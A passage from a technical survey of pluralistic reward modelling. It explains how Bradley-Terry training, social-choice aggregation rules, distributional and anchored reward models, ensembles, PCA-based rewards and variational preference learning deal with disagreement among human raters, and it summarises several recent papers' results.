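| 20 | Two pages longer and one grade clearer | 80% choose the longer |
| 1 | Same length, one grade clearer | 100% choose the clearer |

In a Bradley-Terry model, equal votes imply equal score gaps. Two extra pages and more clarity win no more votes than one extra page, so the model can fit both common comparisons only by giving clarity a negative weight. The single unanimous comparison is too rare to correct this. The best fit is about 1.04 points per page and −0.48 per grade of clarity, so the model predicts that the clearer of two equally long answers will win only 38 per cent of the time.

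Several 2026 papers explore ways around the problem. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the negative result from linear scores to polynomials of limited degree. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that Pareto optimality holds when the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, unlike those in the example above. Accounts of their work differ on whether such rebalancing also ensures majority consistency. Nasipuri and colleagues write that the majority axiom still fails, while Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write that a reweighted loss satisfies both axioms.

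Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. In the length example, a bonus for the two-paragraph answer is enough. Because each correction applies only to a particular answer, it does not help to score answers the model has never seen. The researchers therefore added a second method that also penalises the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a data set with each annotator's labels, the linear part alone produced 16 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

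These results apply most directly to a reward model whose final layer is trained on fixed features. Training the whole network changes the features too. To study the effect of richer features, Dong and colleagues split a model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from features that fail to tell answers apart and one from preferences that no single score can fit. For example, suppose three answers beat one another in a circle, each by two votes to one. To match the votes, each answer must score ln 2, or about 0.69, above the one it beats, but the score gaps around the circle must add up to zero. Coarse features can hide this conflict by treating two of the answers as the same, and richer features expose it.

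In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the total loss was often lowest with features of intermediate richness. The conflict alone can't explain this. Richer features allow every score that coarser ones do, so with unlimited data and a flexible final layer, using them could not raise the lowest achievable loss. Limited data or imperfect training probably explains the higher loss with richer features.

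### One rater per pair

According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2025) defended ordinary training by showing that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency if a single rater labels each pair. This doesn't contradict the five-rater example, in which all five raters judge every pair and the model has to fit 60–40 splits. With one label per pair, no pair is split. As long as the labels don't form a circle, some ranking agrees with all of them, and unrestricted scores can reproduce that ranking.

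But the "majority" on each pair is then one person. If a developer draws one of the five raters at random for each of the three pairs, the labels will match the order supported by the majority of all five (A, B, C) only 36 per cent of the time. They will put B first 40 per cent of the time and form a circle in the remaining 24 per cent.

Many preference data sets have one label per pair, so that part of the assumption is realistic, but a real network may not treat each pair separately. If different raters judge thousands of similar pairs, the same weights have to fit all their labels, and the network's behaviour may again resemble Borda count.

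Developers can also collect several labels and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, regardless of the margins. Xiao and colleagues get the same rule by changing the loss. In the five-rater example, A beats two rivals, B one and C none, so A comes first.

### Weighting each person's labels

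A developer who knows which rater supplied each label can give some people's labels more weight in the loss. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyze what this weighting can achieve. They assume that every person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. They also assume that the finished system faces pairs of answers like those in its training data and chooses between the two answers in each pair with the probabilities that the reward model predicts.

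Under these assumptions, the system gives each person the same average utility as one that picks a rater at random for each pair and follows that rater's choice. This follows from the equation behind the Borda theorem. In the five-rater example, the system chooses A less often against B than a random rater would, and more often against C. Over all three pairs, it chooses A, B and C each exactly as often as a random rater would.

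If each rater always answers the same question the same way, and each rater's weight stays the same across questions, the outcome matches a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person by lottery and selects that person's favorite outcome. Changing the weights changes each person's chance of being picked, so it can produce any mixture of individuals' ideal outcomes, but nothing else.

Some good compromises cannot be reached by mixing the raters' ideal policies. Suppose Ana and Ben use a chatbot that faces two questions equally often. On the first, Ana gains 10 units from a detailed answer and Ben loses 1. On the second, Ben gains 10 and Ana loses 1. Detailed answers to both questions would leave each of them 9 units better off than brief answers to both. But Ana would ideally get detail only on the first question, and Ben only on the second. If the mixture gives Ana's ideal a weight of w,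 the chatbot gives detail on the first question with probability w and on the second with probability 1 − w. Whatever w is, their combined utility is no higher than if the chatbot tossed a coin each time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility. The loss is small when people's preferences are similar, and it was limited in the paper's four data sets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. A developer could reach the compromise between Ana and Ben by letting Ana alone label the first question and Ben the second, but the developer would need to know who cares more about each question.

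Under a random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying, because a person's label matters only when the lottery picks that person, and then the honest choice is best. The incentive to misreport under Borda count does not contradict this, since the two results concern different uses of the scores. Lying helped A's supporters by moving A from second place to first. That matters a great deal if later training makes the language model produce the top-scoring answer nearly every time, and much less if the system chooses answers with the predicted probabilities.

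### Protecting the worst-off group

*Max-min aggregation* replaces the average with the utility of whichever group fares worst:

choose π to maximise the smallest U_g(π) over all groups g

where U_g(π) is the average utility that the language model π gives to group g. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version for RLHF in 2024. For Ana and Ben, treated as groups of one, max-min aggregation selects detailed answers to both questions.

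The method needs much more information than pooled training. Anonymous comparisons are not enough, because the developer has to estimate each group's preferences separately, either from recorded identities or by sorting raters into types based on several choices from each rater. Someone also has to decide which groups count, and a group's average can hide a badly treated minority within it.

The hardest requirement is a common scale. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities doesn't change how that group ranks the options, but it can change which group is worst off. In the Pell Grant case, with the same gains and losses as before, the chatbot's best policy depends entirely on where each group's zero is set.

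| Zero point for each group | How often max-min aggregation mentions the grant |
|---|---|
| Its utility when the chatbot omits the grant | Never |
| Its utility when a coin toss decides | 50% of the time |
| Its utility from the answer it prefers | 91% of the time |

Comparisons alone can't determine the right zero point. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the coin toss as the zero point. They also study a softer rule that maximises average utility while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. They prove that the solution is a weighted average with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The weights apply to people's estimated utilities rather than their labels, so the rule can reach compromises that no random dictatorship can.

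The researchers tried this on 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, describing each answer by 15 features and fitting a separate set of preferences to each rater's choices. Maximising average utility, pooled training and a random dictatorship each left some raters worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors removed the worst outcomes, but average utility fell further as the floor rose. A small number of raters accounted for most of that drop.

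These raters' utilities are estimated from forced choices, not from reports of how satisfied they were. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to one person, the size of a preference reflects how consistently that person chose. A rater who always picks the shorter answer will therefore seem to care a lot about length, even if it hardly matters to them.

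## Experiments on labels that do not say who gave them

The weights and floors in the last section require a record of who made each comparison. Anonymous comparisons show how evenly raters split on each pair of answers, but not which choices came from the same person. Several research groups have tried to represent disagreement with such data anyway, usually by making an assumption about the raters or collecting a little extra information.

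### What votes on pairs leave out

Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so even unlimited anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations. Asking people to choose their favourite of the three answers can distinguish them, because nobody in the first population would choose B, but a third of the second would.

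A developer would want to know which population is real, because a chatbot that gives answer B would give everyone their second choice in the first population, but would give a third of users the answer they like least in the second.

With three answers, votes on pairs and first choices together determine how common each ranking is. Someone who prefers A to B but doesn't put A first must have the ranking C, A, B, so the share of people with that ranking is the share who prefer A to B minus the share who put A first. This is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the first population and 0.5 − 0.33 ≈ 0.17 in the second. The same subtraction works for the other five rankings, but it fails with four answers. Four answers have 24 possible rankings and so 23 unknown shares, while asking for people's favourites from every set of two, three or four answers gives at most 17 independent numbers, so the developer would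 have to ask for complete rankings.

Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person, even without the person's name, would also tell the two populations apart. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second, only a third of those who prefer A to B do.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, state that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same votes on pairs of answers, and that those votes cannot reveal what share of raters would put each answer first. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, conclude that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers. They attribute this result to Qin and colleagues, while *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with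 a similar argument for three-way or otherwise richer feedback.

However, rankings do not show how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant case, a poorer pupil ranks the grant first whether it is worth 2 units to her or 10. Theorem 3.4 of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the impossibility result behind that case, therefore still applies. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also applies the theorem to DPO.

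Even the votes on a single pair can have many explanations. For the earlier 60–40 vote, the formulas of Saravanan and colleagues allow the share of raters with no preference to be anything from zero to 80 per cent, and lasting disagreement to be anything up to a ceiling that falls as that share rises. They also simulated questions that each called for one of three responses: treating the split as noise, building personal scores, or asking again. With 512 anonymous labels per question, a program chose the right response about as often as it would have by chance. It needed both repeated labels from the same raters and labels with a "no preference" option, up to 64 of each per question, to choose reliably among all three.

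A strong enough assumption about the raters can make hidden types identifiable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, assume that there are exactly two types and that each type's choices follow its own Bradley-Terry model. They prove that comparisons then determine both sets of scores, apart from exceptional cases. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this requires at least five answers, all compared with one another. That number is plausible because five answers give ten pairs to determine nine unknowns, which are four score gaps for each type and the share of raters in one type. Four answers would give only six pairs for seven unknowns.

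This result doesn't contradict the example of the two populations, which has only three answers and raters whose individual choices never vary. But it depends on each rater's choices varying exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If they don't, the fitted types may reflect the wrong formula instead of real groups. Ordinary preference data also rarely contain all ten comparisons of five answers to the same prompt.

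### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023, and later distributional reward models, including the one for *Diverging Preferences*, built on it.

In the *mean-and-variance* version, the network reads a prompt and an answer a, then outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a). These define a bell curve, or normal distribution, of the values that different raters might place on the answer. The predicted probability that a rater prefers a to b is the probability that a value drawn from a's curve exceeds one drawn from b's:

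P(a ≻ b) = Φ( ( μ(a) − μ(b) ) / √( s(a)² + s(b)² ) )

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so it turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. If the means are one point apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that a wins 76 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, the prediction falls to 59 per cent. When a rater has chosen a over b, the loss is

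− ln Φ( ( μ(a) − μ(b) ) / √( s(a)² + s(b)² ) )

and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The model can thus account for a close vote in two ways, by moving the means together or by widening the curves.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it represents two opposed camps badly. The *categorical* version instead uses a fixed row of evenly spaced values u₁, u₂, …, uₙ and predicts the probability p_i(a) that answer a has each of them. The probability of a win adds up the combinations in which a's value is higher, counting ties as half:

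P(a ≻ b) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i(a) · p_j(b) · w_ij, where w_ij is 1 if u_i > u_j, ½ if they are equal, and 0 otherwise

The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability for the chosen answer. Suppose the possible values are 0, 1 and 2. An answer that half the raters love and half hate has probability ½ at 0 and ½ at 2, and an answer that everybody finds passable has probability 1 at 1. The model correctly predicts a 50–50 vote between them, while still giving the first answer a wide distribution and the second a narrow one.

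The same rater judges both a and b, but both versions draw the two values independently, as if different raters had judged them. If half the raters valued every answer five points lower than the other half did, the votes would not change, so no method based on comparisons could detect the difference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem in which the answers are numbers a between 0 and 1 and the hidden context is a coin toss. An answer below 0.8 is worth a. An answer of 0.8 or more is worth 2a if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The average utility of every answer is therefore a, so 1.0 is best on average. But 1.0 loses to every answer below 0.8 when the coin lands tails, so its average win rate is only 55 per cent, the same as that of 0.45. An ordinary reward model followed these win rates closely, as the Borda theorem predicts.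 The distributional models gave wide ranges of utility to the answers above 0.8, where the coin matters, and narrow ranges to the rest.

Their second test used the Anthropic data set that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, in equal parts. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated an explained variance:

r² = variance of μ(a) across answers / ( variance of μ(a) across answers + average variance within an answer's range )

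An r² of 1 would mean that the answer alone settles its value. Lower numbers mean that hidden context matters more.

| Labels used in training | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

As expected, r² fell for both models when the researchers mixed the labels. The drop is more informative than the r² values, which depend heavily on the model's design. The mean-and-variance model reached 0.53 on the combined labels, but the categorical model reached the same value on harmlessness labels alone. A developer with one mixed data set and nothing to compare it with could not tell from an r² of 0.53 whether the labels followed two conflicting instructions. The conflict between the two instructions in this test may also be larger and more regular than differences in taste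 between people following the same instruction.

The researchers suggested comparing answers by the low end of their score ranges as a safeguard, so that a safer answer can rank above a contested one with a higher average score.

### Fixing the scale of the spread

In the mean-and-variance model, different variances can produce the same predictions. The model predicts a 60–40 vote when the number inside Φ is about 0.25. Means 0.36 points apart with standard deviations of 1 give this number, and so do means 3.6 points apart with standard deviations of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, state that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the predictions unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

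Because raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. A wider range on one prompt than on another therefore need not mean that the first divides people more, although a developer looking for divisive prompts needs this comparison. Many data sets also contain only two answers per prompt. The two variances then affect the vote only through their sum, so the votes cannot show which answer is the divisive one. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so it will produce particular variances, but these may depend as much on its architecture and training as on the raters.

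Fang and colleagues propose to fix the scale with *anchors*, which are judgements about single answers. Suppose that raters also say whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These judgements correspond to two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the scale of values. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of raters who place the answer above each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that have those shares below them. Then

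s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

For example, suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84 per cent of raters call an answer acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69 per cent call another answer acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

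Fang and colleagues train the model on the sum of two losses. One compares the predicted votes with the actual share of raters who preferred each answer. The other measures how well the model predicts whether an answer falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. They prove that the estimated means and variances approach the true ones as both data sets grow, at a rate limited by the smaller data set.

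They then trained versions of Llama 3 on four data sets in which several real or simulated raters had judged each pair. Existing data sets seldom include ratings such as "acceptable" and "good", so the researchers took their anchors from a reward model called Skywork and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of models with three billion weights on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

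| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Predicting a variance without anchors gave no clear advantage over the Bradley-Terry model. Adding anchors raised accuracy in every case shown, and in a test with a smaller network, half the anchors were enough to beat nearly all the other models. The gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where two of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 56.3 and 58.2 per cent, below the 59.3 per cent of the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares.

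Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model and scored its answers with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. The anchored models remained effective throughout training. The model without anchors and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels soon led the language model towards answers that UltraRM scored lower. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers instead, choosing by the low end of each range worked better than by the high end.

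The anchors may have helped because they contain judgements from capable outside systems, which none of the three comparison models received. This benefit would be unrelated to disagreement. Giving a Bradley-Terry model the same outside scores would show how much of the gain comes from the extra information.

The experiments also depart from the theory, whose formulas need the share of raters who place an answer above each threshold. Fang and colleagues instead gave each answer one outside score and checked whether it passed each threshold. A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would shrink every range towards zero. In practice it cannot fit them perfectly, so some spread remains, but this spread may reflect how hard the outside score is to predict rather than how much people differ. Anchors did weaken a strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations, which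 suggests that the variance carries separate information but does not show that the information is about raters.

Even with anchors from real raters, the variance would combine lasting differences between people with passing moods.

### Ensembles that match the vote

A separate range of values for each answer also doesn't show which values belong to the same rater. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider this harmless when a system makes a single choice, but not when it takes several steps in a row. Suppose half the population values steps A and B at 1 point each and C at 0, and the other half values C at 1 point and A and B at 0. All three steps have the same range, half at 0 and half at 1. But A followed by B gives the first group two points and the second group none, while B followed by C gives each group one.

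One remedy is to learn several reward functions, each of which scores every answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues do this with an *ensemble*, a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. They call an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers A and B, the functions that score A higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, functions with a total weight of 0.6 should score A higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this weight and the share of raters.

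A small ensemble can be close to perfectly calibrated. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters and weight them equally, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 for 25 raters. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε is always enough for an error of ε. But the developer can't see anyone's complete preferences. The researchers also prove that, assuming P ≠ NP (a standard conjecture in computer science), no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt whose vote shares are known exactly.

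They therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. The first reward model learns to match the vote shares. The next model trains on the remaining errors, then the program recalculates all the weights and the process repeats. Because the targets are vote shares, the data must include votes from several raters on each pair, but need not identify the raters.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on four data sets. Three contain human judgements, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, contains scores from other models.

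| Data set | Pairs | Average raters per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (simulated) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On prompts held back from training, ensembles of two to four models already had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models. The models' rankings of 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts also differed, but were most alike on Reddit TL;DR, a small summarization data set.

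The baseline, however, was very easy to beat on pairs that divided the raters. It counts a single reward function as voting entirely for whichever answer scores higher, so after a 60–40 vote its squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. Predicting 50–50 without reading the answers would give an error of only 0.01, and this constant prediction beats the best single function whenever the majority is below 75 per cent. An ensemble of two equally weighted models with exactly opposite scores would always predict 50–50, and it would probably pass the test on MultiPref, where the average majority is 63 per cent. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, with a score gap of 0.41. The experiment shows that ensembles can represent split votes, but comparing them with a Bradley-Terry model's probabilities would be a fairer test of whether they do so better.

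An ensemble could match the votes and still contain a reward function that nearly everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outlier functions without losing much calibration, but what counts as an outlier depends on how much raters disagree. An outlier must conflict with raters at least β times as often as the best possible function does, plus a margin. On MultiPref, even the best function conflicts with at least 37 per cent of the recorded choices. With β = 3, the cut-off would be above 100 per cent, so no function could be an outlier. The guarantee is more useful for data such as Reddit TL;DR, where raters mostly agree.

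Calibration also doesn't show that the functions in an ensemble correspond to real people. An ensemble with only the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A would be perfectly calibrated for both populations at the start of this section. For the hesitant raters in the earlier 60–40 example, such an ensemble would represent one shared, weak preference as two opposing groups. Halpern and colleagues accept the first limitation and aim only to find an ensemble that matches the votes. A developer could use that ensemble to offer several answers side by side, to let users pick the model they like, or to vary the answers in proportion to the weights.

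Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues look for reward functions that satisfy different combinations of comparisons. Their program starts with many random functions and puts the comparisons in random order. It works through the list and discards every function that gets the current comparison wrong, unless that would leave none. It repeats this selection with new orders, makes small random changes to the surviving functions, and then runs the whole process again on the changed functions. A minority's comparisons sometimes come early in the list, so functions that fit them can survive. In their tests, which included simple games and simulated robots, the method was better than existing ones at finding suitable reward functions for each hidden group.

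The supporting theorem assumes that raters make no errors, but with real labels the method could keep a function because it fits someone's misclicks. The search can also find views that nobody holds. In the population split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, each of the six possible rankings agrees with one side of every vote, and none satisfies all the comparisons that another satisfies plus extra ones. The method therefore has no basis for rejecting the four rankings that nobody holds.

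### Directions of preference

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) can produce many reward functions with fewer resources. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies PCA to comparisons in a method called Decomposed Reward Models.

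A language model or existing reward model first turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, φ(x, y), called an embedding. For every comparison, the program subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's:

v = φ(x, y_c) − φ(x, y_r)

The method then runs PCA on these differences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that each resulting direction w_k serves as a separate reward function, which scores an answer by w_k · φ(x, y), a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. One direction might correspond to length and another to formality, but the method does not guarantee that a direction has a simple meaning.

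Suppose the answers in each pair differ by one page, half the raters always choose the longer one, and the other half always choose the shorter. The length of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one is then +1 and −1 equally often. These differences average zero, so a pooled reward model gives length no weight. PCA finds a direction for length because the differences vary widely, and a developer can use that direction to reward either long or short answers.

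PCA would find the same direction if the raters had chosen at random. Reversing a label changes the difference vector v to −v, which lies on the same line and has the same length. The labels affect PCA only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts before measuring variation. If answers vary a lot in length and the average difference is small, length will be a leading direction whether raters disagree about it or don't care. The directions therefore describe mainly how the compared answers differ, and researchers need other evidence to tell which differences matter to raters.

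That evidence comes from the new user, who makes a few comparisons. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, use a formula that Decomposed Reward Models also took from an earlier method, HyRe. For each direction w_i, the program calculates

m_i = average over the user's comparisons of ln σ( w_i · v )

which is higher the better that direction alone predicts the user's choices. The direction's weight is then

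k_i = e^(m_i) / Σ_j e^(m_j)

and the user's personal score for an answer is the weighted sum of the scores from all the directions.

PCA does not determine which of two opposite directions to use, so Kalra and colleagues keep both. Suppose the directions are length and formality, and a user consistently chooses answers that are two units longer than the rejected ones but equally formal. The values of e^(m_i) are 0.88 for "longer", 0.12 for "shorter" and 0.5 for each of the two formality directions. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.25 and 0.25. The two formality weights cancel, so the user's score rewards length. If only "more formal" had been kept, the score would have rewarded formality too, although the user showed no preference for it.

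Because m_i is an average, ten such choices give the same weights as one. Extra comparisons reduce the influence of a single odd choice but do not make the personal score more decisive. The formula accepts any number of comparisons, so a new user can stop after a few.

Kalra and colleagues' method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), extends the idea to machines that move or drive. A rater compares two *trajectories*, which are records of what a machine did over time, instead of two chatbot answers. Decomposed Reward Models could use embeddings from large language models, but there is often no comparable model for robot control, so P3L trains its own. It makes two versions of a trajectory by hiding different parts of it, then adjusts the embeddings until the two versions lie close together and a different trajectory lies further away. It then applies PCA, estimates a new user's weights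 and trains a controller to maximise the resulting personal score.

The researchers tested P3L in four simulated environments with several competing goals. In the driving environment, for example, the goals were to go fast, keep to the right-hand lane and avoid collisions. They compared it with variational preference learning, which needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater. They report that P3L predicted users' held-out choices more accurately and produced controllers of comparable quality, while taking much less computation to train. It also adapted to users whose goals were not in the training data.

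They also built a version for data that identify the raters. It pulls together the embeddings of trajectories that the same rater preferred and pushes apart those that different raters preferred, so it can learn from how one person's choices relate to each other. The anonymous version doesn't use the labels when it trains the embeddings, and PCA uses them only through the average difference. The anonymous version must therefore learn nearly everything about a user's taste from that user's own comparisons.

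## Experiments with simulated raters

When a data set records which comparisons came from the same rater, a model can learn to predict a rater's later choices from a few earlier ones. Researchers usually test such models on simulated raters first, because they know those raters' exact preferences and can check whether the model has learned them.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024, and many later rater-conditioned reward models build on it or use it as a baseline. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes how VPL works.

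A language model first turns the chosen and rejected answers in a rater's comparisons into embeddings. A network called the *encoder* condenses these into a mean m and a standard deviation s for each entry of the rater vector z. Each pair defines a bell curve, from which the program draws that entry at random. Wider curves express more uncertainty about the rater and make the vector vary more between draws. Kim and Kim gave the encoder up to eight comparisons per rater and used vectors with 1,024 entries.

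A second network, the *decoder*, takes the prompt, an answer and the rater vector, and outputs a score r(x, y, z). The Bradley-Terry model then applies to that rater's scores:

P(A ≻ B | x, z) = σ( r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z) )

The two networks train together to maximise the following quantity, averaged over raters:

average of ln σ( r(x, y_c, z) − r(x, y_r, z) ) − β · KL( q(z | D_h) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here D_h is the set of comparisons by rater h, and q(z | D_h) stands for the encoder's bell curves. N(0, I) gives every entry a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term rewards correct predictions of the rater's choices. The second is a penalty with its own weight β, unrelated to the β that restrains a language model during later training. For each entry of the vector, the penalty before weighting is

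½ ( m² + s² − 1 − ln s² )

An entry with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a penalty of 0, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.32.

The encoder receives the same choices that the decoder has to predict, so without the penalty the vector could store those choices, which would be useless for new prompts. After training, a new rater makes a few comparisons, the encoder turns them into a vector, and the decoder can score any answer for that rater without retraining.

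### How the benchmarks build their raters

Kim and Kim tested VPL on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, which Poddar and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated on several qualities. UF-P-2 has two types of rater. One always chooses the answer rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always chooses the answer rated higher for honesty. If answer A is rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and answer B is rated 4 for both, the first type chooses A and the second chooses B. UF-P-4 adds a type that chooses by the rating for instruction-following and another that chooses by the rating for truthfulness.

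A third benchmark, PersonalLLM, has more varied raters. Each rater has a personal set of weights for ten existing reward models and prefers the answer with the higher weighted total (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Using Context Is Not Enough*). For example, with only two reward models, answer A might score 2 on the first and 0 on the second, while answer B scores 1 and 3. A rater with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would prefer A, by 1.8 to 1.2, but one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would prefer B, by 1.6 to 1.4.

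Both designs limit what a test can measure. The UF-P benchmarks change the prompts between training and testing but keep the same types of rater, so a model only has to recognise a type from training. PersonalLLM's raters can differ only in the ways its ten reward models differ.

### Posterior collapse

On the UF-P benchmarks, VPL often stopped using the rater vector, a failure called *posterior collapse*. The encoder gave every rater means near 0 and standard deviations near 1, which brought the penalty to zero. When Kim and Kim replaced the vector with random noise, the predicted probabilities barely changed, so VPL was in effect a pooled reward model.

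They suggest two reasons why the decoder learns to ignore z, the encoder's vector. Early in training, the encoder has trouble condensing long, ambiguous texts, so its vectors are unreliable. The decoder also receives the full prompt and answer, which is enough to predict many choices without knowing the rater. Once the decoder ignores z, changes to the encoder no longer improve predictions, and the penalty pushes the encoder's output towards the standard bell curves.

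Kim and Kim's method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), makes three changes to VPL. The first creates an imaginary opposite for each rater by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. In a successful VPL run on a simple data set about pets, such opposites had received vectors with reversed means and similar spreads. SPL encourages this pattern with an extra loss:

½ ( 1 + cos(m, m_swap) ) + η · ½ ( 1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap) )

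The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first part is zero when the means are exact opposites and has its maximum of 1 when they point the same way, so it penalizes an encoder that does not distinguish a rater from his opposite. The symbol ℓ stands for the logarithms of the variances, and η sets the importance of the second part.

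The second change passes the rater vector through further transformations, so that the possible vectors can form several clusters instead of one bell-shaped cloud. The encoder supplies an additional list of numbers, c, which SPL splits into a part that reverses when the choices are swapped and a part that stays the same:

c_d = ½ ( c − c_swap ) and c_s = ½ ( c + c_swap )

The reversing part, c_d, controls how each transformation shifts the vector, and the constant part, c_s, controls how it stretches the vector. This division helps preserve the mirror pattern.

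In the third change, the rater vector rescales and shifts each answer's embedding before the decoder scores it, so that a clear vector can affect the score more than an uninformative one.

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, SPL reached 62.2 per cent pairwise accuracy on UF-P-4, compared with 57.1 per cent for VPL and 57.4 per cent for the pooled model. The differences were smaller on UF-P-2, where SPL scored 63.7 per cent, VPL 62.7 and the pooled model 62.6. Since the simulated raters follow fixed ratings, most of the possible improvement remains to be made.

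Kim and Kim measured collapse by the share of entries in the vector whose means varied noticeably between raters. On UF-P-4, with up to eight comparisons per rater, this share was zero for VPL at every penalty weight they tried, and between 77 and 96 per cent for SPL. But a vector can vary between raters without improving accuracy. On UF-P-2, about 90 per cent of VPL's entries varied under the best penalty weight, and its accuracy was practically the same as the pooled model's.

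Removing the changes one at a time on UF-P-4 showed that the transformations mattered most. On their own, they raised accuracy to 59.1 per cent, and adding either of the other two changes raised it to about 62 per cent. The decoder change helped when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. With the smaller Llama model, SPL's accuracy was then 61.4 per cent with this change and 58.1 per cent without it. SPL also needs a fair number of comparisons from each rater. When each supplied only two to four, it beat the pooled model by just over one point.

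### Past comparisons as context

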